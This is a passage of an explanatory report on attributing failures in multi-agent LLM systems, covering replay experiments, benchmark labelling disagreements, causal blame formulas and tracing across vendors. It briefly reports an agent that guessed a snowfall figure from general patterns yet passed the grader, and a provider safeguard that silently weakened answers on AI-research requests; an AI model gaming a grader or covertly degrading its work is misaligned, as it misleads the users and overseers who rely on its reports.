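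The record therefore has to contain the task, the starting state, the configuration, and the full request and result of every call, in order. Even then, a developer can restore only some parts of a run:

| Part of the run | Can a developer restore it? |
|---|---|
| Prompts, messages and settings | Yes, from a complete record |
| Earlier tool results | Yes, by returning the saved results |
| Open-weight model | Yes, by keeping a copy |
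| Hosted model | Only while the provider offers the same version |
| Local files and running programs | Yes, from a snapshot that covers both |
| Remote database | Only if there is a way to undo each change |
| Live website | No, unless someone saved a working copy |
| Sent emails and payments | Usually not |

Files and running programs must be captured in the same snapshot, because restoring only one of them leaves them inconsistent (*DeltaBox*, 2026). Remote services are harder to restore. Rewinding an agent's conversation does not undo its database updates, so the system in *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the old values whenever an agent changes a database and can write them back later. In tests on system and database administration, saving these values and taking local snapshots added 1% to 3% to the time a task took.

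*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that payments and sent messages often cannot literally be undone. It found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. If a provider has retired one of the models, the developer can only re-run the task with a substitute, and any improvement may come from the new model rather than the correction.

### Why one successful re-run proves little

If the report is correct when the developer adds the year and re-runs the task, the added year may have fixed the error, or the researcher may have found the right filing by chance.

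Language models normally choose each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely token. Hosted models can still vary at zero because a provider's server processes requests from many customers in batches. The batch size can change the order in which the chips add numbers, and rounding makes the total depend slightly on that order. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the text may then diverge. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) credits this explanation to Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that published it in September 2025. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that users can't control this variation, since the same request may land in a different batch each time.

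Providers can remove this variation, but doing so can slow the server. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which a server was handling eleven requests at once. When one of them required repeatable output, the server's total speed fell by 56%, because every request had to use a slower method. LLM-42 instead checks only the requests that need repeatable output. Developers with a local model have an easier option. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) found that a model replays exactly when it handles one request at a time with a fixed random seed.

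Repeatable output makes the original failure easier to study, but chance can still affect the comparison with the corrected run. Correcting a request changes its text, and even a harmless change of wording can alter what the later steps do.

Tools can also respond differently when a task is re-run. In one of Luan and colleagues' replays, Wikipedia rejected a request that it had answered in the original run, because it had received too many requests.

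Luan and colleagues collected 536 failures from three multi-agent systems running DeepSeek-V4-Flash at temperature zero on web tasks, and re-ran each one three times. The same failure recurred in 68% of complete re-runs, and in 81% when SymTrace played back the steps before the fault. In most cases SymTrace had only two or three steps to play back, and its advantage grew when there were more. They also re-ran 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 of them failed at least once.

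A re-run can succeed without fixing the fault. In one task, the agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, but the pages they retrieved did not contain the data. On a complete re-run, the system answered 30%, and the grader accepted it, although the system acknowledged relying on general weather patterns.

### Measuring the effect of a step

To separate the correction from luck, the developer needs a control. This means re-running the task many times from the same step with the original output left in place, and many times with the correction:

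```
effect = success rate with the correction - success rate when re-run unchanged
```

Suppose the revenue report comes out right in 14 of 20 runs with the year added and in 6 of 20 without it:

```
effect         = 14/20 - 6/20 = 0.70 - 0.30 = 0.40
standard error = sqrt( 0.70 × 0.30 / 20  +  0.30 × 0.70 / 20 ) ≈ 0.145
95% interval   = 0.40 ± 1.96 × 0.145 ≈ 0.12 to 0.68
```

Adding the year probably helps, but forty runs are too few to show whether it helps a little or a lot. With only five runs of each kind, 4 successes against 2 would give the same difference in success rate, 0.40, but the interval would run from roughly -0.15 to 0.95, so the correction might do nothing. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many runs.

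*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses this difference to score how well AI models diagnose failures. The agents in the study handle refunds, recalls and stock for a simulated online shop. For each of 62 failures, a model reads the whole run and picks one step and a replacement action for it. The original agent then continues five times with the replacement and five times without it. Replacements chosen by Grok 4.7, the highest-scoring of 13 models, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points (95% interval 40 to 63), though none of the differences between models was statistically significant.

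In one of these failures, an agent sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation for late deliveries. Seven models rewrote the email, and the agent then succeeded five times out of five, compared with once out of five when re-run unchanged. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund one step earlier. The agent never succeeded with that change, compared with three times out of five without it.

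Canale and Soulis selected failures that rarely resolved without intervention, but unchanged re-runs from randomly chosen steps still succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without this control, researchers would have credited those successes to the diagnosis.

The rate of lucky recovery also varies greatly between systems. Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, corrected local mistakes in 50 failed runs from each of seven combinations of agent system and test, and compared the results with unchanged re-runs:

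| System and test | Succeeded unchanged | Succeeded with correction | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, MMLU | 1.0% | 47.2% | 46.2 (33.0 to 60.0) |
| MathChat, MMLU | 1.0% | 42.0% | 41.0 (28.6 to 53.8) |
| ChatDev, MMLU | 8.0% | 35.8% | 27.8 (15.8 to 39.9) |
| MathChat, OlympiadBench | 28.0% | 51.0% | 23.0 (7.9 to 38.4) |
| MathChat, GSMPlus | 42.1% | 49.4% | 7.3 (-3.0 to 17.7) |
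| Magentic-One, GAIA | 2.7% | 7.6% | 4.9 (-2.9 to 12.8) |
| MrlX, BrowseComp-Plus | 9.5% | 5.8% | -3.7 (-11.0 to 2.5) |

After correction, MathChat's success rates are almost the same on OlympiadBench and GSMPlus, two sets of maths problems. But on GSMPlus, most of the runs that succeeded would probably have done so without the correction.

### Testing a diagnosis with DoVer

*DoVer* ("do-then-verify"; Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses replay to check a model's diagnosis. GPT-4o divides the log into "trials", each starting when the system makes a new plan. For each trial, it proposes a faulty step and writes an edit to either the coordinator's plan or the coordinator's instructions to another agent. DoVer tests each edit three times by restoring a saved checkpoint, applying the edit and letting the system continue. Ma and colleagues had to collect new failures because the logs published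 with Who&When don't contain enough information to restore a run.

A diagnosis counts as "validated" if at least two of the three runs succeed. It is "refuted" if the agents followed the edit in at least two runs but made little or no further progress. The table omits the few partially validated diagnoses.

| Tasks | Edited trials | Successful runs | Validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
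| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – |

In one refuted case, the model's diagnosis was that a web-browsing agent had failed to find a data file. The agent had already opened the file, so telling the agent to open it again changed nothing. Refutation is weaker evidence in other cases, because a different correction to the same step might have worked.

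Many tests were inconclusive because the agents couldn't carry out the edit. One edit required the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent could only scroll a page at a time. After Ma and colleagues added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer solved three cases that had been inconclusive.

DoVer's main results include no unchanged re-runs for comparison. If a system succeeds on 30% of unchanged re-runs, a useless edit will pass the two-out-of-three test about 22% of the time. The 49% on GSMPlus is especially doubtful, since Huang and colleagues found that 42.1% of MathChat's failures on those problems disappeared without any correction. Luck could explain much of DoVer's result, though subtracting one figure from the other would be wrong because the two studies probably used different models.

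The results on GAIA are more convincing. DoVer used Magentic-One there, and in Huang and colleagues' test, re-running that system unchanged fixed only 2.7% of failures. Ma and colleagues also tried two methods that criticise the final answer and then try to improve it, but neither fixed any of the 26 GAIA failures from Who&When.

### How many re-runs does it take?

Each suspect step needs its own corrected and unchanged runs:

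```
re-runs = suspect steps × 2 × runs of each kind
```

The revenue trace contains six model calls, so testing all of them with 20 runs of each kind takes 240 re-runs. At 38 seconds or less per run, that is at most two and a half hours. A Magentic-One run with 29 model calls would need 1,160 re-runs, and each would take much longer. Testing so many steps also produces false alarms, because about one harmless step in twenty will have a 95% interval that excludes zero. Testing combinations of steps requires far more re-runs, since each additional step doubles the number of combinations.

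Developers can avoid most of this re-running by having a model read the log first and replaying only the steps it rates most likely to have caused the failure. Chen and colleagues tested this on TraceElephant, their benchmark of fully recorded failures. An AI agent proposed up to three suspect steps and described what a correct output would have been. During the replay, software changed the input to the suspect step to steer that step's agent away from the mistake. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more failures out of 220, and agent accuracy from 65.9% to 66.7%. When the method was not given the right answer to the task, step accuracy rose from 26.1% to 27.6%.

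The gain may be small because the test covered only the three steps after the change and did not run the task to the end. Chen and colleagues chose this limit because many of the tasks would have failed anyway, and random variation builds up over longer runs. In the revenue example, such a test could show that the researcher now finds the right figure, but it might stop before the final report.

The scoring may also understate replay's value. Under TraceElephant's rule, the blame falls on the checker, so a method that named the coordinator would get no credit, even if it correctly showed that adding the year fixes the revenue report.

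### Could the correction give the agent the answer?

The analyst received 4.0 billion for both years and correctly calculated "Growth: 0%". Suppose the developer replaces this with "Growth: 10%". The report comes out right almost every time, so the analyst's step appears to have a very large effect. This result would lead the developer to blame the analyst, even though the correction relied on a figure the analyst never received.

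This may have affected some of the results above. In Huang and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the corrections, and it was probably stronger than the models that ran the agents. Three of the four clear improvements were on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, where a stronger model may simply supply the right answer when it corrects a step.

The most direct safeguard is to allow only corrections that the agent could have written with the information it had. Under this rule, the analyst could have replied, "These figures are identical, please check the years", but not "10%". *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tests whether agents can recover from their own mistakes and follows a similar rule. Its repair guidance leaves out values that appear only in the reference solution. *CARE* (2026), which describes how to train customer-service agents on corrected mistakes, cuts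 off the record at the moment of the error. The model that writes the correction still sees a diagnosis made with hindsight, so each correction must also pass several independent checks.

*CausalFlow* (2026) looks for the smallest edit that makes the run succeed. This discourages a complete rewrite, but a small edit can still contain the whole answer, such as changing "0%" to "10%".

Canale and Soulis require the correction to be a single tool call, and their software deletes free-text explanations and shortens other text, so the diagnosing model can't pass the agent a plan. That model can still use hindsight, because it has read the whole run, including facts the agent learned only later. But many successful corrections did not supply an answer. Actions that made the agent read something it had skipped raised the success rate by 41.1 percentage points, compared with 46.5 for actions that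 redid the faulty operation. The two groups cover different failures, so the comparison is approximate.

Further controls can show why a correction worked. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) compares adding the missing information to an agent's message with making the message longer without it. *EDIT* (2026), a study of AI models that grade exams, compares rewriting the suspected step with rewriting a random one. Rewriting the suspected step led to the right mark in 33.5% of cases for biology answers and 22.0% for history answers, compared with 30.0% and 16.6% for a random step. Choosing the right step therefore added relatively little to the success of rewriting a step and trying again.

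Shah avoids outside information by having the agent's own model redo the suspect step. If the outcome often changes, it was still undecided at that step. However, every later step runs again too, so a harmless early step can appear important because a later step doesn't repeat the real mistake. Shah therefore chooses the latest step where redoing it still makes a clear difference. In the revenue example, if redoing the researcher's step often fixes the report but redoing the analyst's or checker's never does, Shah's method selects the researcher's step.

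Shah confirmed that the method works only on small artificial examples with known causes. The method also can't find a mistake that the model makes every time, because a new attempt never produces the correct version. The developer has to write a correction for such a mistake and control what it contains.

### Failures with no wrong step to replace

Sometimes an agent's only mistake is stopping too early. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, used replay on 596 failed customer-service runs to look for the first action after which the correct final state could no longer be reached. Only 66 runs (11.1%) contained such an action. In most of the others, the agent stopped while it could still have completed the task.

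For those runs, Naagarajan and Streif label the point where the agent gave up, which is usually at or near the end. A rule that always names the last step, without reading the log, therefore matched 67% to 96% of the labels across the benchmark data they examined. On failures with a step that replay could confirm, the same rule did little better than chance.

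## Why do people with the full record still disagree about which agent is to blame?

Suppose a developer replays the revenue task many times and finds that any one of three corrections fixes the report. The coordinator can ask for "revenue for 2025", the researcher can return the figure for the right year, or the checker can look up the year. Two engineers may accept these results and still blame different agents because they use different rules for choosing among steps that all mattered.

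### Three rules, three agents

Who&When's formal rule blames the coordinator for the earliest mistake that mattered, and TraceElephant's blames the checker for failing to catch it.

Another benchmark comes closest to blaming the first false statement. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 22 computer science students label failed runs that averaged 156 steps, and kept 1,140 of the runs. The students looked for the earliest step that introduced a decisive error that no later step repaired. If an agent faithfully carries out a wrong instruction, the label goes to the instruction, but if the agent adds an error of its own, as the researcher did with the wrong year, the label goes to the agent's step.

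| Rule | Agent it blames | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run | Coordinator | Who&When |
| First false statement that nobody repaired | Researcher | LongRCA Bench (closest match) |
| Last missed chance to recover, by an agent assigned to check | Checker | TraceElephant |

TraceElephant and LongRCA Bench can assign blame to different agents when a checker misses an earlier error. In one LongRCA run, an agent planning a trip recorded nightly hotel prices as totals for two nights. Later checks corrected the food budget but left the hotel cost alone. LongRCA Bench assigns blame to the agent that recorded the prices, while under TraceElephant's rule the blame would probably fall on whichever agent was responsible for those checks.

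Applying a rule also takes judgement. One of LongRCA's labelled errors is an instruction that asked for new code but didn't mention connecting it to the existing program. A labeller could treat the missing year the same way and blame the coordinator.

Who&When's labelling instructions differ from its formal rule. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) told their labellers to pick the agent with the "most serious mistake" and accepted that this is partly subjective. That mistake may come later in the run than the one the formal rule picks. *AgentRx* (2026) disputes one of the resulting labels, which blames a browsing agent for failing to open some documents. The agent later recovered from that problem, so the problem can't have caused the failure.

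TraceElephant has a similar gap. Chen and colleagues formally define the failing step as the earliest one after which every possible continuation fails. In the revenue example, the coordinator could still have questioned the figures when it wrote the final answer after the checker's approval. Until the last step, some possible continuation would nearly always succeed, because models' replies vary. Labellers therefore have to use the agents' roles to decide when recovery was no longer realistic.

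Some researchers avoid choosing a single step. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, marks three things separately: the decisive error, the point after which the agent doesn't recover, and the first visible sign of trouble. In the revenue example, these could be the researcher's wrong label, the checker's approval, and the identical figures in the analyst's input. *SIRCA* (2026) describes a method that returns a set of root causes and needs an extra stage to pick one when a benchmark accepts only one answer. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, notes that the field hasn't agreed on what an attribution method should find.

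### Three experts mark every mistake

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines how much experts differ when they don't have to choose one step. Its benchmark, MP-Bench, contains 289 runs, of which 169 come from Magentic-One (33 steps on average) and 120 from Captain-Agent (8 steps on average). Three experts, hired after interviews and a trial task, independently read every run and judged each step correct or incorrect. For each step they marked incorrect, they explained the problem and described what the agent should have done. The work took about 346 hours in total.

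Of the steps that at least one expert marked as a failure, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and just one marked the other 56.1%. Some disagreements are about the right way to do the task. For example, one expert may expect the agents to search the web first, while another may accept starting with code, so they mark different steps.

These percentages make the disagreement look larger than it was, because they leave out every step that all three experts considered correct. Based on these percentages, when one expert marked a step, a second expert also marked it about 48% of the time.

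Yeonjun In and colleagues then ranked the steps in each run by how many experts had marked them. They had each model read each log three times and ranked its answers in the same way. To compare the rankings, they used a score called nDCG, which is 1 for a perfect match and gives more weight to steps near the top. Suppose all three experts marked the researcher's step, two marked the checker's and one marked the coordinator's, but a model ranked the checker first and the researcher second. In the simplest version of the score:

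```
model's ranking = 2/log2(2) + 3/log2(3) + 1/log2(4) ≈ 4.39
ideal ranking   = 3/log2(2) + 2/log2(3) + 1/log2(4) ≈ 4.76
score           = 4.39 / 4.76 ≈ 0.92
```

The model scores 0.92 even though its first choice differs from the experts'. The results below use a stricter version of this score, which counts only the top five steps and gives more weight to steps that more experts marked.

| Model | Long runs (Magentic-One) | Short runs (Captain-Agent) |
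|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| o3-mini | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Random ranking | 0.13 | 0.31 |

Combining three models raised the best scores slightly, to 0.50 on long runs and 0.82 on short ones. The researchers also had GPT-5.1 compare each model's explanations with the experts', and most models scored between about 7.4 and 8.3 out of 10.

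### Do single-answer labels explain the low scores?

From these results, In and colleagues conclude that models scored low on earlier benchmarks because of the single-answer labels, not because they lack ability. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because marking every faulty step is a different task from choosing one decisive step. MP-Bench's experts follow a guide that has them judge whether each action was correct, so a harmless mistake counts as much as one that causes the failure.

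The scores aren't comparable either. A random ranking gets 0.31 on MP-Bench's short runs, whereas a random guess finds the labelled step in about one in nine of Who&When's. To isolate the effect of the labels, the researchers would have to score the same models on the same runs both ways, which they don't report doing.

Model ability must be part of the explanation, since newer models do much better than GPT-4o on Who&When's own single-answer labels. On MP-Bench, o3-mini also did no better than chance on short runs, getting 0.41 on the simplest version of the score compared with 0.42 for a random ranking.

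People may agree more when they have a rule for choosing a single step. Chen and colleagues' three labellers for TraceElephant had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps before they discussed their labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. These scores can't be compared directly with MP-Bench's percentages. It's also unclear how many runs had more than one independent label, because Chen and colleagues write that they divided the runs evenly among the labellers.

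LongRCA's labellers also chose a single step, and they agreed less. Across 310 pairs of independent labels, the role matched in 66.1% but the step matched in only 40.3%. In 38.1% of pairs, the two labels were more than 20 steps apart. Zhang, Feng and colleagues had experts settle the disagreements and removed 60 of 1,200 runs, some because they were still ambiguous.

These figures partly support In and colleagues' argument. The best method in LongRCA's main test matched the final label in 24.1% of runs, which is far below a perfect score but much closer to the 40.3% agreement between two people.

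People agree more easily on the type of failure. For *From Assistant to Agent* (2026), a study of AI systems that test computer security, two researchers sorted the causes of failures in 60 runs into categories and could choose several per run. Their average kappa, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.71. A team that only wants to know whether most of its failures come from planning or from tools may not need to agree on which step to blame.

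Using several AI models as judges doesn't solve the problem, because different models often disagree and related models may agree only because they share the same tendencies. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* that GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer in 52 of 57 runs. Among less similar models, the pair that agreed most often, GPT-5.5 and o3, did so in only 21.

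### When does a step count as a cause?

Theories of causation offer more formal ways to compare the agents. The simplest is the but-for test, under which a mistake caused the failure if the run would have succeeded without it. All three mistakes in the revenue example pass this test, so we can't use it to choose between them.

The but-for test can also clear every model. Suppose three models vote on the revenue growth and all three wrongly answer 0%. If one had correctly answered 10%, the other two would still have outvoted it, so no single model's mistake counts as a cause under the test.

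Under Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of actual causation, a mistake in such a case is a cause if the outcome would depend on it after some permitted change to the rest of the situation. If model B's answer changes to 10%, the vote depends on model A, so A's wrong answer is a cause. The same reasoning applies to B's and C's wrong answers.

The limits on these changes matter when one event causes an outcome that another would otherwise have caused. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle, and Suzy's breaks it a moment before Billy's would have. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) treats Suzy's throw as a cause but not Billy's. Similarly, if two agents both try to delete a file, the one whose command ran first caused the loss, even though the file would have been deleted anyway. To apply this distinction, an investigator needs a reliable record of the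 order of events.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a degree of responsibility, which measures how close a cause came to being decisive:

```
responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)
k = the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on this cause
```

In an 11–0 election, five voters would have to switch before any remaining vote became decisive, so each voter has responsibility 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each winning vote is already decisive, so each voter on the winning side has responsibility 1. Their responsibilities don't have to add up to 1.

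If all three models are wrong, correcting one changes the result only if another is also corrected, so each has responsibility 1/2. If only two are wrong, correcting either one changes the result, so each of those two has responsibility 1 and the correct model has 0.

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a fixed total of blame instead. Each model's share is the probability that its correction changes the final answer when the models are corrected one at a time in a random order. If all three are wrong, the second correction changes the answer. Each model comes second in a third of the possible orders, so each gets 1/3 of the blame. If two are wrong, whichever of those two is corrected first changes the answer, so each gets 1/2.

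In the revenue example, correcting the coordinator, the researcher or the checker alone would fix the report, so each has responsibility 1 and a Shapley share of 1/3. The Shapley shares are the same in the three-model vote, even though fixing the vote takes two corrections. The degree of responsibility does show this difference, which a developer planning a repair would want to know.

Both calculations depend on which causes the investigator includes. If all three voting models read the same wrong database record, correcting it would fix all three answers. The record would then have responsibility 1, but only if the analysis includes the database.

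### No blame formula satisfies every reasonable demand

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, proved that no formula can have all of these properties:

- **Efficiency.** The agents' blame adds up to the whole loss.
- **Symmetry.** Agents whose corrections would help equally get equal blame.
- **Invariance.** An agent whose correction would never help gets no blame.
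- **Performance monotonicity.** An agent doesn't get more blame for changing its behaviour if the system does at least as well as before and the other agents behave as they did.

For example, suppose a researcher agent fetches a company filing, and an analyst agent ignores it and guesses wrong. Their shares of the blame add up to 1.

| Filing the researcher fetched | What would have fixed the answer | Researcher's blame | Analyst's blame |
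|---|---|---|---|
| Right one | The analyst reading it | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong one | The researcher fetching the right one and the analyst reading it | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Efficiency, symmetry and invariance together determine these numbers. But the analyst ignores the filing in both cases, so the result is equally wrong, and performance monotonicity doesn't allow the researcher's blame to rise from 0 to 1/2 when it fetches the wrong filing. No method can therefore have all four properties. Many people would probably give up performance monotonicity here, since fetching the wrong filing seems worse than fetching the right one.

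Triantafyllou and colleagues want to keep at least a weaker form of this requirement, because blaming agents more for behaving better gives them a bad incentive. In one of their simulations, an agent can override another agent's moves and does best when it predicts them accurately, but the Shapley value didn't give it the least blame when its predictions were accurate.

They propose a formula called average participation, which satisfies a weaker form of performance monotonicity but may leave part of the loss unassigned. The table applies it and three other formulas to the earlier examples, leaving out the revenue analyst. Marginal contribution is the improvement from correcting one agent alone. The Banzhaf index resembles the Shapley value but gives every combination of other agents equal weight.

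| Blame for each faulty agent | Revenue example | Vote, all three wrong | Vote, two wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Banzhaf index | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average participation | 1/3 | 4/21 | 3/7 |

Marginal contribution assigns three times the actual loss in the revenue example and none of the loss when three voting models are wrong. In that vote, the Banzhaf index assigns 1.5 times the loss and average participation assigns 4/7 of it.

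Investigators also have to decide how to assign blame when they aren't sure how an agent behaves. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that this uncertainty should never increase an agent's blame, a principle they name after the jurist William Blackstone. To follow it, they give each agent the lowest blame consistent with the evidence. In their simulations, using a single best estimate of the agents' behaviour often blamed an agent too much. Their method never did, but it left more of the loss unassigned as the uncertainty grew.

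Their formulas concern average performance over many runs. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) deals with particular events within a run, which is closer to what someone investigating one wrong report needs to know.

### What could the agent have known?

An agent can cause a failure without deserving blame for it. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) describes a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. In Chockler and Halpern's theory, blame is an agent's expected responsibility, given what it knew when it acted.

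An investigator could estimate the coordinator's blame in the same way. Suppose a request for "the latest revenue" returned the right year in nine of ten earlier runs. The coordinator's expected responsibility is then about 1/10, even though its request was decisive this time. If the request often fails because the company usually publishes late, the mistake was easier to foresee and the coordinator's blame is higher.

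It isn't clear what a language model "knew", so an investigator has to rely on what was in its prompt. The coordinator left out the year, even though its prompt contained the user's question about 2025. The analyst's prompt contained identical figures for two years, which was a reason to ask for a check. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) applies this idea in its rule for choosing the failing step, which favours the first step where the agent had enough information to act correctly.

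Blame also depends on each agent's role. The analyst was supposed to calculate growth and did so correctly, whereas the checker was told to confirm the year of every figure. That makes the checker look more blameworthy, unless it had no way to find the year. Engineers who agree on every cause can still disagree about what an analyst should notice or how much a coordinator should spell out. Writing down each agent's duties would settle more of these disputes than recording a longer trace.

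### Does a developer need to know who is to blame?

A developer could reply that none of this matters for debugging, because the aim is to find the easiest change that works. In the revenue example, the best fix may be to make `find_revenue` reject any request without a year, rather than to change any of the four agents. This would protect against vague requests from every agent that uses it.

Wang, Wang and colleagues, who developed the attribution method DCFA, argue that the decisive error is also the most useful place to make a repair. Shen and colleagues' results suggest that steps chosen by judgement are a poor guide to when an agent should start again. They restarted two coding agents from many points in the agents' own failed runs and measured how often each restart succeeded. The success rate falls as the run goes wrong, and each step's share of the responsibility is its share of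 the total fall:

```
share(step) = (success rate before the step - success rate after it) / success rate at the start
```

Suppose the revenue system succeeds 60% of the time from the start, 40% after the vague request, 10% after the wrong label and 0% after the checker's approval. The coordinator's share of the blame is then 33%, the researcher's 50% and the checker's 17%. Under this rule, the researcher's step is decisive because the success rate falls most there.

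Four AI judges each read 47 failed runs by one of the agents and looked for the first mistake in each run. Only 7 of their 188 answers matched the step where the success rate fell most, and at 66% of the steps they named, it didn't fall at all. Abandoning a run at the best measured point and starting again raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57%, but doing so at a judge's chosen step lowered it by 3 to 8 percentage points.

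The judges were looking for the first mistake, which isn't necessarily where the agent loses most of its chance of success. The 47 runs also cover only 21 tasks, all of which the agent sometimes solved, and measuring its success rates took an average of 331 continuations per run. But the results show that a label can look reasonable and still be of little use for deciding when to restart.

Shen and colleagues' measure can also miss a fault worth fixing. It compares each action with the agent's own usual behaviour, so if the coordinator always left out the year, the success rate would already be low at the start and wouldn't fall at that step. The coordinator's share would be zero, even if adding one sentence to its prompt would fix most of the reports.

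The easiest fix for one failure may also leave a larger problem in place. Requiring a year in every request would prevent this particular error, but a checker that approves reports without looking anything up would still miss a wrong currency or the wrong company. The developer should compare requiring the year with fixing the checker by testing each repair on a range of past failures. If different companies supply the coordinator and the checker, they may also disagree about who should pay for the repair, and testing won't resolve that disagreement.

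## What happens to attribution when several companies supply the parts?

Suppose an investment firm runs the revenue system but buys most of its parts. Models A and C come from one provider, model B from a second and model D from a third. The firm sends its model calls through a router, a service that chooses which model answers each request. Another company runs the researcher, and a data vendor runs the `find_revenue` tool server. Each company holds a different part of the record:

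| Company | What its records can show | What it can't see alone |
|---|---|---|
| Investment firm | The user's question, its own agents' prompts and replies, the final report | The researcher's steps, and which model really answered |
| Maker of the agent framework | Code and release notes | The run itself, if the firm hosts the framework |
| Router | Where it sent each request, and any retries | How the provider produced the answer, and whether it was right |
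| Model provider | Requests to its own models, and the versions, servers and safety filters involved | Other providers' calls, and what happened to its answers |
| Researcher's operator | The request it received, and its own model and tool calls | The user's question, and the finished report |
| Data vendor | The query, the result and the state of the database | Why the agent asked, and how it used the result |

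Suppose also that the checker usually objects when two years have identical figures. It approved this report because model D was busy and the router sent the request to a cheaper model. If the router returned the name "model D" anyway, the firm's trace shows model D approving a bad report. Model D's provider has no record of the request, and only the router has a record of the switch. The researcher's operator can see that someone asked for "the latest revenue", but not that the user wanted 2025. An investigator who hears from only one company could therefore blame the wrong part, even if that company is honest. A shared `traceparent` would help the investigator match the companies' records, but each company would still have to release its own.

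### When a different model answers

Some model switches leave a clear record. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains what happens when the safety filters on Claude Fable 5 decline a request, which they sometimes do for harmless ones. The refusal arrives as a successful response, not an error. If the developer has named a fallback model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's servers can pass the request to that model and return its answer. The response contains a list of every attempt, but the other signs of a switch vary:

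| Situation | Where the record shows the switch |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 declines before writing anything | The response's `model` field, and a `fallback` block at the start of the content |
| Fable 5 declines partway through a streamed reply | A `fallback` block in the middle; the opening message still names Fable 5 |
| A later turn goes straight to the fallback model | The `model` field and the list of attempts; there is no `fallback` block |

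A tracing library that takes the model's name from the start of a streamed reply would credit Fable 5 with text that Opus 4.8 finished. After a conversation falls back, Anthropic can send that conversation's non-streaming requests directly to the fallback model for about an hour, so a developer who searches only for `fallback` blocks would miss those later turns.

ChatGPT users had less evidence. In July and August 2026, paying subscribers reported in the OpenAI forum thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* that they had selected GPT-5.6 Pro but seemed to be getting answers from a smaller model. The interface still showed Pro, but their browsers' network logs contained a field named `resolved_model_slug` with the value `gpt-5-5-mini`. Another user had earlier reported a similar mismatch between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 in *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days*, based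 on an export of their own data.

In a related discussion, *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, one subscriber gave OpenAI the request ID and exact time of an affected message, and later noted that routing had returned to normal on 26 August. OpenAI closed the main discussion by explaining that it may limit access to some models "based on account activity", but gave no details of its checks. The field name strongly suggests that the smaller model answered, but OpenAI's reply didn't confirm this for any particular message. The subscribers couldn't tell whether a rule had worked as intended or had wrongly flagged their accounts.

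These reports concern a chat product, and OpenAI's API may behave differently. Providers can label such switches. For example, when Claude's apps move a conversation from Opus 5 to a less capable model, Anthropic notifies the user and labels the answer with the model that wrote it.

A provider can also weaken a model's answers without switching models. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5 said safeguards would limit the model's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier AI models, and that the user would not be told. A customer's trace would have contained a poor answer under the correct model name, and an investigator would probably have blamed the model's ability. After protests, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make these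 safeguards visible. Its refusal messages now include a category for such requests.

Even an accurate model name may not identify the version. In August 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) announced an updated GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT and disclosed that ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex still used the July version under the same name. An investigator would therefore need to know which product the user was using and on what date.

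### Three bugs at Anthropic in 2025

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent. Anthropic traced the problem to three separate bugs in the systems that run its models, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises:

| Bug | Models and dates |
|---|---|
| A routing error related to the length of text a server handles | Sonnet 4; 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August |
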